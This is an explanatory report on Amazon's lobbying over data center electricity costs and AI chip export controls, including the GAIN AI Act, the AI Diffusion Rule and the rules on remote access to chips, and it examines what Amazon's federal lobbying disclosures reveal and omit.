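PJM's independent market monitor, which checks the region's power market for unfair prices, attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion that PJM's customers owed for generating capacity in 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. In December 2025 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Amazon and six other companies, asking them to explain their effect on household bills. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national pause on data center construction.

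Amazon replied that month with a study it had commissioned from E3, an energy consultancy. E3 studied several utilities that serve Amazon and estimated that in 2025 a typical 100-megawatt data center would pay its utility about $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. The surplus could help pay for the shared grid.

Both figures could be right because they measure different things. E3 compared a data center's payments with its utility's costs, which is a good answer to the complaint about wires and substations. The market monitor measured how extra demand affects the regional price of capacity, and a surplus at the local utility does not cancel that effect. Amazon paid for the E3 study and operates in places with very different rates, so the result may not apply everywhere.

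Some other numbers in the debate are less reliable. Rallies' *Amazon Signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge to Fund AI Data Center Power Costs* puts the five-year rise in electricity bills near large data centers at 267 percent. That matches the largest increase Bloomberg found in wholesale prices in 2025, but wholesale power is only part of a household bill.

Electric utilities earn a return on what they build, so they generally want data centers as customers, unless the data centers bypass the grid. Their trade group, the Edison Electric Institute, spent $2.33 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 on federal lobbying about "data center issues generally" and other subjects. It told Larreal and colleagues that it supports "responsible data center development" while protecting other customers from cost shifts. The institute's members include both companies that fought Amazon's Susquehanna deal,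 and Amazon also helps fund it, so its positions are a poor guide to Amazon's.

The Data Center Coalition says its members are willing to pay the full cost of serving them, but it resists rates that apply only to data centers. It spent more than $500,000 on lobbying that quarter. Larreal and colleagues count $50,000 of that as specifically about data centers, which is most likely one outside firm's entire fee.

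In 2026 Amazon signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. According to Rallies, signers promise to negotiate separate rates and to fund the power plants and grid equipment their data centers need, whether or not they use the electricity. The pledge goes well beyond covering the cost of a local connection, but it is not binding. Cama (2026) reported in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* that a House committee had advanced a bill that would require state regulators only to consider making data centers pay for new generation.

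### More lobbyists and local bans in 2026

More than 200 companies and groups reported lobbying on data centers in the second quarter of 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier, according to Cama. The count depends on how filers describe their work. If Amazon kept its fourth-quarter wording, a search for "data center" would miss its in-house report. FERC was still considering new rules in July 2026.

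By then much of the opposition to data centers was local. Stan (2026), in *A city paused AI data centres. Amazon probed its engineers*, reported that campaigners had blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In June the city council in Seattle, Amazon's home city, passed a moratorium on new data centers. Three Amazon engineers who had testified for regulation said the company put them under investigation the next day, and they filed a civil rights complaint. In July New York became the first state to pause construction of large data centers.

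In October, the head of Amazon's cloud business publicly criticized about 100 proposed data-center bans, warned that $68 billion of blocked projects threatened the US lead in AI, and promised a $1 billion community fund (Uko, 2026, *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead*). He also blamed foreign countries for spreading misinformation about data centers. City councils and state legislatures decide on most of these bans, and Amazon does not have to report lobbying them in its federal filings.

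## Export controls and the GAIN AI Act

US policymakers argued throughout 2025 about who should get the best AI chips. Amazon buys large numbers of these chips from Nvidia, so it benefits if American buyers get priority. It also ships chips to its own data centers abroad, and strict export controls can slow those shipments.

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give US buyers priority over Chinese buyers for chips. None of the trade entries in Amazon's 2025 lobbying disclosures mentions the bill by name.

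### The trade entry

Amazon reports its lobbying on export controls under TRD, the trade code. In every quarter of 2025, the entry listed trade agreements, customs, tariffs and China, followed by "domestic semiconductor manufacturing and research, export controls, sanctions, and supply chain." It does not mention AI chips, and the semiconductor phrase could refer to factory subsidies or chip tariffs as easily as to exports.

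Amazon had also used this wording earlier, in its report for the fourth quarter of 2022, when the United States first put broad controls on AI chips going to China. After that, only the bills and the number of lobbyists changed.

| In-house report | Bills named under TRD | Lobbyists under TRD |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | FY23 defense bill, EAGLE Act, COOL Online Act, a customs bill | 15 |
| Q2 2023 | COOL Online Act | 20 |
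| Q1 2024 | COOL Online Act | 20 |
| Q1 2025 | COOL Online Act, ENFORCE Act | 21 |
| Q2 2025 | COOL Online Act, ENFORCE Act | 21 |
| Q4 2025 | COOL Online Act, ENFORCE Act | 17 |

All six reports list the same ten agencies, including the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the chip controls. So the entry stayed almost the same through three years of rapidly changing chip policy, and its appearance in 2025 is poor evidence of any new effort.

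As the 2022 row shows, Amazon listed that year's defense bill under trade, so it was willing to do so when it saw a connection. Amazon listed the 2025 defense bill, the main vehicle for the GAIN AI Act, under several other codes but not under trade.

### The ENFORCE Act

The only addition in 2025 was the ENFORCE Act, which concerns AI models more than chips. Congress has used that short name for unrelated bills, but only the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act fits an entry on export controls. A bipartisan group of House members introduced it in May 2024.

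Existing law lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology, but lawyers disagreed about how well it covered AI models, especially openly released ones. The bill would have given the department clear authority to control exports of AI systems that could threaten national security. It could also have required Americans to get a license before helping foreigners develop such systems. Amazon builds its own models and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud, so the bill could have affected both businesses.

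Amazon did not list the bill in its report for the first quarter of 2024, when the bill had not yet been introduced. By the first quarter of 2025 the bill had expired with the old Congress, and Amazon listed it as "draft bill - no numbers," which suggests that the company expected a new version. The same label still appeared in the first-quarter 2026 text that Quiver Quantitative republished, and after five quarters it is weak evidence of active lobbying.

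### What Amazon wanted from chip policy

Amazon's interests did not all point the same way:

- As a buyer of Nvidia chips, it competed for a limited supply with other cloud companies and with customers abroad.
- It designs its own AI chips, called Trainium. In 2025 it rented them out through its cloud instead of selling them to other companies, so limits on chip sales to China cost it much less than they cost Nvidia.
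- It runs data centers on several continents, including in Gulf states for which exporters of advanced chips already needed US licenses.
- By the end of 2024 it had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, a developer that trains models on Trainium and campaigns for strict controls on China.

Amazon also can't easily do without Nvidia as a supplier, which gave it a reason to avoid a public fight over Nvidia's exports, whatever it thought of them.

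### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule divided countries into three groups. Companies could ship advanced chips fairly freely to 18 close allies, but almost none to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The remaining countries faced caps on how many chips they could import.

A large American cloud company could apply for a special status that let it build in the capped countries without using their quotas. In return, it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the US and its close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one capped country.

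Amazon was big enough to have a good chance of qualifying under these terms, and qualifying would have given it an advantage over smaller cloud companies. But the percentages would have limited where it could expand.

The clearest public objection linked to Amazon came from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Amazon. ITI urged the administration not to issue the rule, arguing that it would arbitrarily limit American companies' sales abroad and hand markets to competitors. Microsoft asked under its own name for looser treatment of the middle group, and Anthropic asked the new administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Amazon's trade entries do not name the rule, but Amazon may still have submitted a written comment, which those entries would not cover.

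On May 13, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The next month Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill, with the support of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would have added a test to the licensing of advanced chips:

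1. A company that wanted to ship them to China or another country under a US arms embargo would apply to the Commerce Department for a license.
2. It would certify that US customers had had the first chance to buy the chips, and that it had no backlog of US orders.
3. It would also certify that the sale would not delay US orders or take manufacturing capacity from them, and that the foreign buyer was not getting a better price or better terms.
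4. The department would have to refuse a license if the company could not certify all this. It could still refuse one on national security grounds if the company did.

The bill also appealed to cloud companies because of its exemption for "trusted" American companies. A company that met conditions such as security and ownership requirements could send chips to its own sites in many foreign countries without applying for a license each time. For Amazon, that would have meant faster shipments to places like the Gulf and a better position in the queue for Nvidia's chips.

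### Amazon's reported support

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft openly backed the GAIN AI Act, while officials from Amazon's cloud division privately told Senate staff that they supported it. Amazon declined to comment to Reuters. The Reuters article was a follow-up to the Journal's story and does not independently confirm it.

The report is believable because it describes a specific contact with a specific audience, and Amazon stood to gain from both main parts of the bill. But it is one newspaper's account of private conversations, and it doesn't show how hard Amazon pushed or whether the company cared more about the queue for chips or the exemption. Anthropic's support for the bill adds little to this evidence, because Anthropic takes its own positions on export controls and had defended a diffusion rule that Amazon's trade group opposed.

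If Amazon's lobbyists did have these conversations, they could have reported them under trade, where "export controls" is broad enough to cover them, or under defense and intelligence, as part of their work on the defense bill. Amazon listed that bill in the third quarter with the numbers of both the House and Senate versions, according to the text that Quiver Quantitative republished. Banks tried to amend the Senate version. The lobbyists' names don't settle which heading Amazon would have used, since nine of the 11 on its fourth-quarter defense page also appear on its trade page.

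The fourth-quarter entries are even less helpful because they cite the defense bill only as an enacted law, and Congress had removed the GAIN AI Act from the bill before passing it.

### The arguments over the bill

Supporters of the act based their case on the short supply of Nvidia's best chips. Startups and universities had much less buying power than the largest technology companies. Supporters argued that if a Chinese company got a chip that an American one was waiting for, it hurt the United States both by leaving American developers with less computing power and by giving a rival more.

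Nvidia denied that there was a problem to solve. It said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would restrict competition in every industry that uses mainstream computing chips.

If Nvidia really serves American customers first, it should be able to certify that easily for existing orders. Promising that a sale will not delay future American orders is harder, because the company has to predict demand and factory output months ahead, and a wrong guess could bring legal trouble. A cautious seller might therefore give up sales that would have harmed nobody.

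The case for the GAIN AI Act depends largely on whether chips made for China compete with chips made for Americans for the same inputs. Few American buyers wanted the H20, but a weaker chip can still use manufacturing capacity and memory that could have gone into a better one. If those inputs are the bottleneck, the act's supporters are right that exports reduce American supply, even when no American wants the exported chip. Otherwise, blocking the sale mostly costs Nvidia money.

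The White House also opposed the bill, and according to press reports its officials urged Congress to reject it. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, had argued that the United States should want other countries to build their AI on American chips, since otherwise they would buy from Huawei. Analysts at two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Brookings Institution, also criticized the bill. Critics commonly worried that lost sales would leave American chip designers with less to spend on research.

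These concerns about foreign markets were a stronger objection to the diffusion rule, which limited sales to most of the world. The GAIN AI Act's certification applied to China and other embargoed countries, where the United States already restricted sales of the best chips. Supporters could also argue that China intended to replace Nvidia with its own suppliers regardless of what the United States allowed.

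The startups that the bill's supporters talked about would not necessarily have shared in Amazon's gains. A right to buy first is most useful to a company that can place huge orders, and the bill would have given American buyers priority over Chinese buyers without giving a university any priority over Amazon.

### What happened to the bill

The defense bill the Senate passed in October 2025 included the GAIN AI Act, but the House version did not. In early December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Washington that the act would do the country even more harm than the diffusion rule. Negotiators left both the act and the preemption of state AI laws out of the final text.

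On December 8, the day after they released that text, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. The government would take 25 percent of the revenue.

The rules BIS published for these sales in January 2026 kept part of the bill's idea. They required exporters to show that the United States had enough supply and that production for China would not take capacity from American customers. They did not include the exemption for cloud companies' own foreign sites, so Amazon got some of the protection for US buyers that it had reportedly supported, but not the easier shipments abroad.

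### How others reported the same issues

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025 is much more specific than Amazon's. It lists the GAIN AI Act as H.R. 5885, the SPEED Act on environmental permits as H.R. 4776, and the diffusion rule by its docket number, BIS-2025-0001. A search for the GAIN AI Act by name or number would find Anthropic's report but miss Amazon's trade entry.

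Budget does not explain the difference, since Amazon spent nearly six times as much on lobbying in 2025 as Anthropic, which spent $3.1 million according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Amazon has many more subjects to cover, but naming the GAIN AI Act would have taken only a few words, and Amazon names bills on most of its subjects. Its fourth-quarter patent entry, for example, lists three bills with their House and Senate numbers.

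Anthropic's report is better for finding out which bills the company followed, but no better for finding out what it wanted. The report describes the company's interest in both bills as "all provisions," which doesn't show whether Anthropic supported or opposed them. It still listed the diffusion rule more than seven months after the administration abandoned the rule. Anthropic also used the same text and the same five lobbyists under two issue codes, computers and science, so the codes don't separate one subject from another.

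For the third quarter of 2025, the trade group ITI's *Lobbying Report* (2025) listed "remote access security" and "AI Diffusion" under trade, along with the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to verify where advanced chips are. It also cited one amendment to the Senate defense bill by number. Amazon helped fund ITI that year, but its own trade entry includes none of these items. ITI's members also include chip companies, so the list may reflect their concerns more than Amazon's.

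### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Export controls traditionally apply when someone ships a chip, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in a data center outside China. Reuters reported in August 2024 that state-linked Chinese organizations had sought access to restricted chips through the cloud services of Amazon and its rivals, often using Chinese intermediaries. Renting out the chips was generally legal, and Amazon said that it complied with all applicable US laws.

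The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as well as their export. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would affect Amazon's cloud business more directly than the GAIN AI Act would have, but Amazon's lobbying disclosure for the first quarter of 2026 doesn't name it.

BIS then acted without waiting for the Senate. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Cloud providers will probably have to check more carefully who their customers are and who owns them, including customers that rent through a reseller. The effect on Chinese developers could be large. *US chip curbs, distillation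 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that if the Chinese lab Moonshot lost access to such data centers entirely, it expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more.

As of December 3, 2026, Congress was again considering stricter chip export controls as part of the annual defense bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026). Amazon's lobbying report for that quarter is due on January 20, 2027.
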